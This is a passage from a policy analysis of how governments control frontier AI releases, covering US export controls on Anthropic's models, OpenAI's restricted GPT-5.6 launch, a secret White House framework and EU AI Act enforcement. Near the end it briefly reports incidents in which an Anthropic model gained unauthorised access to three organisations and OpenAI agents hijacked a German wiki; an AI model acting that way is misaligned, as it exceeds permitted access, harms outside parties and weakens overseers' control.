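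There is no sign that CAISI made any of the decisions. The executive order does not mention CAISI and gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through the director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Lutnick signed the letters to Anthropic himself. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown negotiated with Lutnick and other senior officials. If CAISI did think highly of the original safeguards, its opinion either reached Lutnick too late or did not change his mind.

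### What OpenAI could expect after 12 June

Before 12 June, OpenAI could have dismissed a government threat to force a leading American model off the market, much as a television station could ignore the broadcasting regulator that Ayres and Braithwaite describe. The administration had opposed AI regulation, and in 2025 it had scrapped a Biden-era rule on AI exports on the grounds that the rule would have "stifled American innovation". Then it forced two of Anthropic's models off the market, although the company was worth more than $900 billion and was preparing to go public.

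In the first section's terms, a developer complies if c < p × L. Suppose, using invented figures, that a two-week restricted launch would cost OpenAI $100 million in lost sales and a worldwide shutdown would cost it $1 billion. OpenAI would then comply only if it put the chance of a shutdown above 10 percent. If its estimate in early June was 1 percent, its expected loss from refusing was $10 million, and it would have refused. If the controls on Anthropic raised its estimate to 30 percent, the expected loss became $300 million, and it would have complied. Using a power against one company can therefore change another's decision even if the government never contacts the second company.

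However, p should count only the extra risk from refusing. Anthropic had not refused to be tested. It told customers in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the US government, AISI and others had tested Fable's safeguards before launch, for thousands of hours in total. If a company that complies still faces a 25 percent chance of a shutdown, complying reduces the risk by only five percentage points. That is worth $50 million in the example, half the cost of the restricted launch. A government that punishes unpredictably therefore gives developers less reason to cooperate. The administration, however, said Anthropic had dismissed a warning. If so, other developers could reduce their risk by responding quickly when officials raised a concern.

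The timing suggests that OpenAI responded to this pressure. It had expected looser conditions, but two weeks after the controls on Anthropic, it agreed to let the government approve its customers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the limited launch as "bad news" and said the company had planned open access.

But OpenAI had other reasons to cooperate, some of which predated the controls. It had promised on 5 June to let federal agencies assess its models before release, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *OpenAI Commits to Pre-Release Federal Model Review Under June 2 Executive Order*. It had also been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for a month, as Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported. A gradual launch was not unusual for a model with strong hacking skills, since Anthropic had chosen one for the first Mythos in April. OpenAI also gave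 a safety reason, which was that its tests could not capture every way people might combine the model with other tools.

The Information reported that Altman told staff the limited preview was the best path to a wide release as soon as possible. A company might say this because it feared export controls, because it wanted to stay on good terms with the officials still writing the framework, or both. Nobody has published evidence that the government threatened OpenAI directly.

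Using export controls also had drawbacks for the government, which could make it more hesitant to use them again. Allies lost a tool they had been using to defend their networks, and some European lawmakers described Washington's power over the models as a "kill switch" and a reason to depend less on American AI. *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, an essay in Transformer by a supporter of AI oversight, argued that the shutdown had not improved safety.

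### The secret framework

The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline and decided not to publish it. On 4 August it went over the document with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026).

Some of the contents leaked. That day, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that it does not clearly define either term. It excludes open models, which anyone can download. During the government's 30 days, the model must stay in a high-security environment that records who uses it. Officials from several parts of the administration share the review, so no single agency is responsible for it.

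The executive order classified the tests and the threshold for covered models, but not the framework. A White House official told Axios that the administration did not have to broadcast something just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the framework's text and for records of its legal authority (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

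The government replied on 30 October that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists a seven-page framework dated 31 July among them. For that document the government claimed, among other exemptions, the one for classified information, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August.

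Some secrecy is reasonable. A developer that knew the exact tests could train its model to score just below the threshold, and a hostile government might use a list of covered models to decide which ones to steal. Neither concern explains why the public cannot read the confidentiality rules or the procedure for choosing trusted partners.

Secrecy also favours the largest companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, while a smaller developer has to guess whether its next model will be covered. Stan (2026) makes this objection in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* and notes that the preview largely left out open-source developers.

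The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, worries about political favouritism. Its article *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes two hypothetical cases. In one, the administration gives one party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election. In the other, it delays a company whose rival the president's family has invested in. There is no evidence that either has happened, but outsiders would struggle to find out if it did.

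### Tim Wu's defence of agency threats

The legal scholar Tim Wu defended this style of government in "Agency Threats", a 2011 article in the *Duke Law Journal*. Regulators often send a warning letter, give a pointed speech or call a company in for a private meeting instead of making a formal rule. Wu argued that such threats can be the best choice when an industry is changing quickly and the regulator is unsure of the facts, though many lawyers regard them as a way to avoid proper procedure. A rule written too early may rest on mistaken assumptions and be slow to correct, while doing nothing may let a harmful practice become established. A threat can change behaviour at once, and the regulator can easily drop it if it proves misguided. Wu thought threats were much harder to justify in a mature industry.

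Frontier AI fits Wu's conditions well. Federal agencies often take more than a year to make a rule, and few officials in early 2025 could have specified what Mythos would be able to do in 2026. The restrictions on GPT-5.6 lasted 13 days. Commerce Department spokesman Benno Kass defended the action against Anthropic by pointing to how quickly the department had addressed its concerns.

The argument applies better to the request to OpenAI than to the letter to Anthropic, which was a binding order. The letter was also a poor warning to other companies, because it was secret and did not explain what Anthropic had done wrong. Bloomberg published it four days later, but developers still could not tell from it how serious a flaw had to be before the government would withdraw a model. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to every company would halt nearly all new launches, because no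 company can yet make a model completely resistant to such bypasses. Just Security concluded that without broader safety rules, the department might have to keep relying on "one-off, private directives".

### Whether a court could intervene

A company that has agreed to an informal request has little to challenge in court, because there is no order to overturn. Export controls are formal orders, but Congress has made them hard to challenge too. The Export Control Reform Act exempts them from the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies usually use to challenge agency decisions in court, so a challenger has to argue that the Commerce Department violated the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave it.

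Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, challenged the controls in court on 23 June, arguing partly that the department had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case after Lutnick lifted the controls, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. No court decided whether giving a foreigner access to a model is an export, so the department can rely on that theory again.

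Anthropic had even less reason to sue. It had already been in court for months over the Pentagon's supply chain risk designation, but it got its models back in 18 days by negotiating with Lutnick.

*National Rifle Association v. Vullo*, the 2024 Supreme Court case that Judge Lin relied on, limits informal pressure by officials. The regulator in that case had allegedly offered to go easy on insurers' unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with gun groups. The justices unanimously held that officials may criticise and persuade companies but may not coerce them in this way. To tell persuasion from coercion, judges often consider the official's wording and tone, the official's power over the company, whether the company perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences.

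The answers to these questions are mixed for the request to OpenAI. The government had just shown how much power it had, but publicly it only made a request and mentioned no penalty. Even if the request was coercive, *Vullo* probably does not apply, because it protects speech. Officials were worried that people would use GPT-5.6 for hacking, and they do not appear to have objected to any opinion that OpenAI or its model expressed. A developer could argue that a model's answers are speech, but it would still have to show that officials meant to suppress them for their content.

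The Supreme Court's prohibition could apply to a similar case with different facts. The Center for American Progress fears that officials might secretly make a model's release depend on its political content, as the administration's order against "woke AI" already does for government purchases. That would be much closer to what the Court prohibited. Anthropic could also have claimed that Lutnick was punishing it for criticising the government. Judge Lin accepted that argument about other measures in August. But Amazon's findings gave Lutnick a separate reason to act, and the restrictions on OpenAI two weeks later made it harder to argue that the government was singling Anthropic out.

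### Putting the power into law

Some of the scheme's critics think the government should be able to stop a dangerous model. The Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, provided the government discloses its reasons and the company can challenge the restriction in court. Under this proposal, Congress might also have the right to overrule the restriction.

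Anthropic took a similar position on the day it had to withdraw its models. It objected to how Lutnick had acted, but said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a transparent process set out in statute. Rasser wants remedies proportionate to the problem and a standard method for evaluating models. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, is more sceptical of the power itself. It points out that all software has vulnerabilities, and asks whether the government can shut down an American model whenever someone reports one in it.

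Lutnick's second letter let approved organisations use Mythos 5 while the public waited for Fable 5. This is a rough model for a more proportionate remedy, and a law could make such a restricted release the first response to a flaw like the one Amazon found.

Clear criteria would also give developers more reason to submit to tests. In the earlier example, the company had little to gain from cooperating because it faced a 25 percent chance of a shutdown even if it complied. If passing a test reliably protected it, complying would remove the whole 30 percent risk and be worth $300 million.

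But with a law, developers would also know what they could safely refuse. A company that does not know what might provoke the government may agree to more than Congress would require, as OpenAI perhaps did when it let officials approve its first customers. Officials who benefit from that caution have little reason to ask for clearer rules.

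## The EU Code of Practice and the fines behind it

The European Union already has the kind of law that critics of the American export controls want. Its AI Act sets out what developers of general-purpose models must do, and since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to fine those that refuse. A developer can meet these duties by following a voluntary Code of Practice, but the duties bind it whether or not it signs. The White House commitments had no such law behind them. The duties took effect a year before the AI Office could enforce them, which allows a rough comparison of how developers behaved with and without the threat of a fine.

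### Binding duties and a voluntary code

Article 53 of the Act requires every company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU to document the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of its training material. Article 55 adds duties for models with "systemic risk", a category meant for the most advanced ones. The European Commission explains that the Act presumes a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. Developers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft, according to a summary by the compliance firm Nemko Digital. These systemic risks include biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing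 AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

A duty to "assess and mitigate" a risk leaves open details such as how much testing is enough, which the Code of Practice supplies. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with contributions from more than 1,400 participants, and the Commission published the result on 10 July 2025. The chapters on transparency and copyright correspond to Article 53, and the chapter on safety and security to Article 55. Under the safety chapter, a developer should write a framework for managing severe risks, send the AI Office a report on each new model and, in most cases, have independent evaluators test the model.

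If a company has signed the code, the AI Office mainly checks whether the company follows it. A company that launches an equally powerful model in the EU without signing has to devise its own measures, report them to the AI Office and explain how they satisfy the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a "gap analysis" comparing those measures with the code's, and warns that the company may receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

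Signing saves a company work and uncertainty. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could also expect smaller fines. But signatories and non-signatories have the same legal duties. A signatory can withdraw from the code at any time, but would then have to show compliance by other means. A company that abandoned its White House commitments, by contrast, had no further obligation to the government.

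### Who signed, and why Meta refused

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026. The best known are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The others are AI Studio Delta, Aleph Alpha, Almawave, Black Forest Labs, Bria AI, Cohere, Domyn, Dweve, Fastweb, LINAGORA, Open Hippo, Pleias, ServiceNow and WRITER. The list had 28 names in April. Eight little-known companies have since disappeared from it and one has joined, but no major developer has left.

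Meta is the most prominent company to refuse to sign the code. Its chief global affairs officer, Joel Kaplan, said in July 2025 that the code created "legal uncertainties" for developers and went far beyond the Act (Kroet, 2025). The Commission maintains that the code adds no obligations. Both positions are understandable. The code specifies measures where the Act states only a general duty, so a company that thinks it could comply with less has a reason not to sign. Meta still has to show the AI Office how it complies with the Act.

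Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It said it supported AI safety but that other parts of the code would harm innovation, and TechInformed reports that it accused them of "overreach". It therefore has to demonstrate compliance on transparency and copyright by other means. xAI later received an F in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, so a signature is weak evidence of good practice. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was on the early list of signatories, and DeepSeek and Alibaba were still missing in September 2026.

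The Trump administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, according to Bertuzzi. The companies could refuse, as Meta did, but the Commission had made signing easier than refusing.

### What the AI Office can do since August 2026

The AI Office's new powers resemble the enforcement pyramid. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, describes them as a sequence of increasingly intrusive steps.

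| Article | Power |
|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information from a developer |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, with access that can extend to its source code |
| 93 | Require a developer to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The AI Office can evaluate a model only if the information it has is insufficient, or if its Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts warns of a systemic risk. It therefore has no general right to test every new model, which AISI tries to do by agreement.

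The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it demands access or changes. If the developer offers to fix a systemic risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the matter. This gives the AI Office a middle option that AISI and CAISI lack. For example, if a safeguard turned out to be easy to bypass, the developer could promise to repair it within a month, and the Commission could punish the developer for breaking that promise.

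For a company with a worldwide turnover of €40 billion, the maximum fine is 3 percent of that, or €1.2 billion. The €15 million alternative sets the maximum only for companies with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1 percent or €7.5 million, for refusing information or access, but Article 101 sets the same 3 percent maximum for those refusals as for other breaches.

The maximum fine depends on turnover in the preceding financial year, so it rises quickly for a fast-growing developer. Based on Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.585 billion, the maximum is about $138 million. In the first nine months of 2026 its revenue was $33.3 billion, enough on its own to raise the maximum to about $1 billion. If the Commission uses revenue from the year before its decision, as it does in competition cases, it could fine Anthropic at least seven times as much in 2027 as in 2026.

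In the terms of the first section, a developer complies if c < p × L. Suppose a company with a turnover of €40 billion could save €20 million by skipping a safety evaluation. If it expected the maximum fine, €1.2 billion, the evaluation would be worthwhile if the company saw more than about a 1.7 percent chance of being caught and punished. Regulators rarely impose the maximum, though. If the company expected a tenth of that, €120 million, the chance would have to be about 17 percent.

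### Why Britain had Mythos and the EU did not

The Mythos case showed the AI Office's weakness before August most clearly. AISI tested the first version in April 2026, but the AI Office had no access to it. Anthropic also turned down a meeting about the model with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier responded that in August the Commission would make sure it got access if it needed it.

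Regnier's answer implies that the missing powers were the problem. They were probably part of it, because Anthropic could decline without risking a fine. But AISI got the model without having any powers either, and OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model before August, though nobody could compel it to. Developers could therefore choose to cooperate with the EU, and the lack of powers explains only why Anthropic was free not to.

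The Act might not have helped even if the AI Office had been able to enforce it in April. Article 55's duties apply once a developer places a model on the EU market, and Anthropic had given the first Mythos only to selected partners, so it could have argued that the model was not on the market. That argument would have been weaker if some of those partners were in the EU, and no court has ruled on how many customers a model must have to count as being on the market.

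AISI's longer record better explains the difference between Britain and the EU. Developers already found AISI's tests useful, and the AI Office had much less to offer. The European Commission's *Call for participants*, issued by the office for a workshop on evaluating systemic-risk models, asked outside experts how to carry out "embedded" evaluations. But the office's inexperience did not deter OpenAI, so Anthropic's own priorities must also have mattered.

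American pressure became important in June. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave the EU access to Mythos 5 in September, three months after promising it, which puts the promise close to the model's launch on 9 June. From 12 June until the end of the month, US export controls prevented Anthropic from keeping that promise without a licence. There is no public evidence that Washington had told the company to deny the EU access in April or May.

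ENISA received Mythos 5 in September. Regnier said on 10 September that the agency was testing it and already had OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). Anthropic had made its promise before August, and Boursorama's *L'UE peut enfin accéder à Mythos* (2026) attributes the result to several months of talks. The threat of enforcement may also have led the company to act sooner, since ENISA got the model less than six weeks after the AI Office gained its powers. The Commission did not say that it had used Article 92.

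The access was also limited. It came three months after Anthropic's first partners got the model, and it went to a cybersecurity agency, whose main interest is finding weaknesses in European networks before attackers do. Anthropic had already released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which the EU still could not access. AISI had not had access to that version before launch either.

### The first formal requests

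The AI Office continued to favour cooperation over confrontation in August. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a page of advice for companies, the European Commission says that "technical compliance dialogues" will remain its first choice and that it may use its powers if the dialogues are not enough. Ayres and Braithwaite also thought a regulator should begin with dialogue.

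Formal requests for information followed within weeks. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, dates the first ones to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Developers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the subjects two days later in Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The AI Office wanted to know:

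- how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model
- how much access they give to outside evaluators
- what they do with safety recommendations from outsiders
- how they monitor the use of a model after its release.

Virkkunen did not name the companies, but said the AI Office had not written to every developer because it was already in close contact with some. This is consistent with the Commission's promise of lighter treatment for cooperative companies, but it does not show that signatories in particular benefited.

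The Commission also asked more than 30 companies how they were complying with copyright rules. They included developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored informal questions about copyright. These lapses are the clearest evidence of how developers behaved while the AI Office lacked its enforcement powers. The duty to publish a summary had applied to new models since August 2025, and writing one takes little work compared with a month of safety testing. Yet many developers published only a cursory summary or none. Some may have feared copyright lawsuits more than an AI Office that could not yet fine them.

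If a company does not answer a first request, the Commission can send a second, more forceful one, and the company risks a fine only if it ignores the second as well. The extra step gives a company that forgot to respond another chance, but it also lets a reluctant company delay.

In October the public learned that the two frontier developers the AI Office was questioning were OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) summarises a Euronews report that the office had sent both companies requests about incidents that summer. One was the Hugging Face hack, and in the other an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The office had first reviewed documents the companies disclosed voluntarily and found them insufficient. Virkkunen's description of the requests closely matched Euractiv's August report, so they may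 be the same ones or a second set.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the code but still received formal questions. By 6 December the Commission was "currently assessing" their replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could begin that month. The AI Office had not yet announced any, and it had not fined a developer or ordered one to change or withdraw a model.

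### What OpenAI had to report

The Hugging Face incident also led to a complaint that the EU had learned of it from a company blog. But a Commission official told reporters on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission privately before their incidents became public, according to *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies*. Euractiv also reported that OpenAI had notified the EU under the AI Act.

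A weaker form of the complaint still holds. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents small technology companies, pointed out that almost everything known about the incident came from the company responsible for it. The Commission heard about it early, but had to rely on OpenAI's description and could not yet demand more.

Lawyers disagree about whether OpenAI had to report the incident. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, argues that it did, but that similar incidents in the future may not have to be reported. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thinks it probably did not, because the Act exempts testing done before a model reaches the market. The question is difficult partly because more than one model was involved. GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale in Europe, but OpenAI said that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible.

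If Küsters is right, the gap is serious, because a law that applies only from launch would miss incidents during testing and development. It would also miss the use of unreleased models to build their successors, which AISI warned Burnham about.

OpenAI later reported incidents inconsistently. It filed an incident report after its agents took over a German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers had discovered that incident, which both OpenAI's monitoring and the AI Office had missed. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that the company had not filed a formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. The Act requires reports of "serious" incidents but does not make clear how serious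 they must be.

Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, told Euronews (2026) that the AI Office should get access to models and run its own evaluations rather than rely on "corporate self-reporting". Unless someone else can find out about an incident, a duty to report works only if the company recognises the incident and decides that it is serious enough. By early August the AI Office had launched a confidential channel for whistleblowers, which could help with incidents that a company's staff know about.

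### Staff and time

A developer deciding whether to take the fines seriously will look at the staff who would build the case. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that Virkkunen told the European Parliament the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) put the unit responsible for evaluations at 36 people in July. By comparison, AISI, which has no enforcement duties, has roughly 100 staff.

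Christoph cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended having at least 160 people supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office also oversees chatbots and other products that run on their maker's own model. It can draw on the Scientific Panel and on its new lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University, but part-time experts cannot replace staff who know a developer's systems well.

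A small team can still handle one or two large cases, and those may be enough to influence other developers, as the export controls on Anthropic probably influenced OpenAI. The Commission took a similar approach with the Digital Services Act, its law on online platforms, and began a case against X within months of gaining powers over the largest platforms in August 2023. None of the early cases led to a fine in the first year, but Christoph argues that they made platforms take the law more seriously.

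The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025, two years after opening its case. An AI case that began in December 2026 and took as long would end in December 2028. If developers release a new generation every four months, as Lord Tarassenko's estimate implies, the Commission would then be fining a company over a model six generations old. The fine could still deter other companies, but it would come too late to reduce the danger from that model.

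Settlements can be quicker. In November 2026 Meta settled a case under the same law without a fine by promising to let users report illegal content in two clicks (Stanciuc, 2026, *Meta avoids EU fine with two-click content reporting*). The AI Act's binding commitments could lead to similar outcomes. A developer that expects a settlement will fear the fine less, but it may agree to fix the problem sooner. For a safety body, a working safeguard next month is usually worth more than a large payment in two years.

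The Commission is also more likely to act when a developer refuses to answer a formal request than when it does too little to reduce a risk. A refusal is easy to prove. Doing too little is much harder to prove, especially when experts disagree about what would have been enough. Answering a request might cost a developer €1 million in lawyers' and engineers' time, but with a maximum fine of €1.2 billion, even a 0.1 percent chance of the full penalty would justify a reply. The threat of a fine is therefore a credible way to get documents, but is less certain to make a company spend months on safety.

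### American pressure and the option to stay out of Europe

Most companies the AI Office might fine are American, and the US government has objected to EU technology rules for years. After the Commission fined X, the US government condemned the decision and barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the platform law, from entering the country. A large fine on OpenAI or Anthropic could bring tariffs or other retaliation against European industries unrelated to AI. The commissioners who approve the fine would have to consider those industries too.

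This pressure has not stopped the Commission so far, though it may still affect the size of a fine or make a settlement more attractive. The Commission fined X, and in September 2026 it placed ChatGPT under the stricter rules of the Digital Services Act, which allow fines of up to 6 percent of turnover. The US government has also restricted Anthropic, which makes it harder for it to argue that governments should leave frontier developers alone.

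The US could also block the AI Office more directly, with new export controls that forbid Anthropic from sharing a model when Article 92 requires it to. The Commission could then fine Anthropic for obeying American law, which would be hard to defend, or order it to withdraw the model from a market where the US had already forbidden its use. A British testing law would conflict with such export controls in the same way.

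A developer can also avoid some of the Act's duties by keeping a model out of Europe. Meta did this in 2024, when it withheld its models that process images as well as text and blamed unpredictable European rules. Leaving the EU market altogether would be far more expensive. If the company with a turnover of €40 billion makes 20 percent of its sales in the EU, it would give up €8 billion in sales a year to avoid a maximum fine of €1.2 billion.

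Delaying a single model is much cheaper, as it would be in Britain. The same company's European sales are about €670 million a month. If a month's delay cost it 2 percent of that, as in the earlier example, it would lose about €13 million, which is less than the €20 million cost of the evaluation. It could launch in the US first, see what problems emerged, and bring the model to Europe once it had an answer for the AI Office.

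Keeping a model off the EU market is most useful to developers for the models that worry governments most. A developer that restricts a dangerous model to a few American partners loses few European sales, and it can argue that the AI Office has no claim on a model that isn't sold in the EU. The Commission reads its powers more broadly, since its guidance on the code mentions requests for access throughout a model's "entire" life. Until a court settles the question, the AI Office's legal claim is strongest for models that Europeans can already use, while AISI and CAISI, which cannot compel anyone, often see models earlier.
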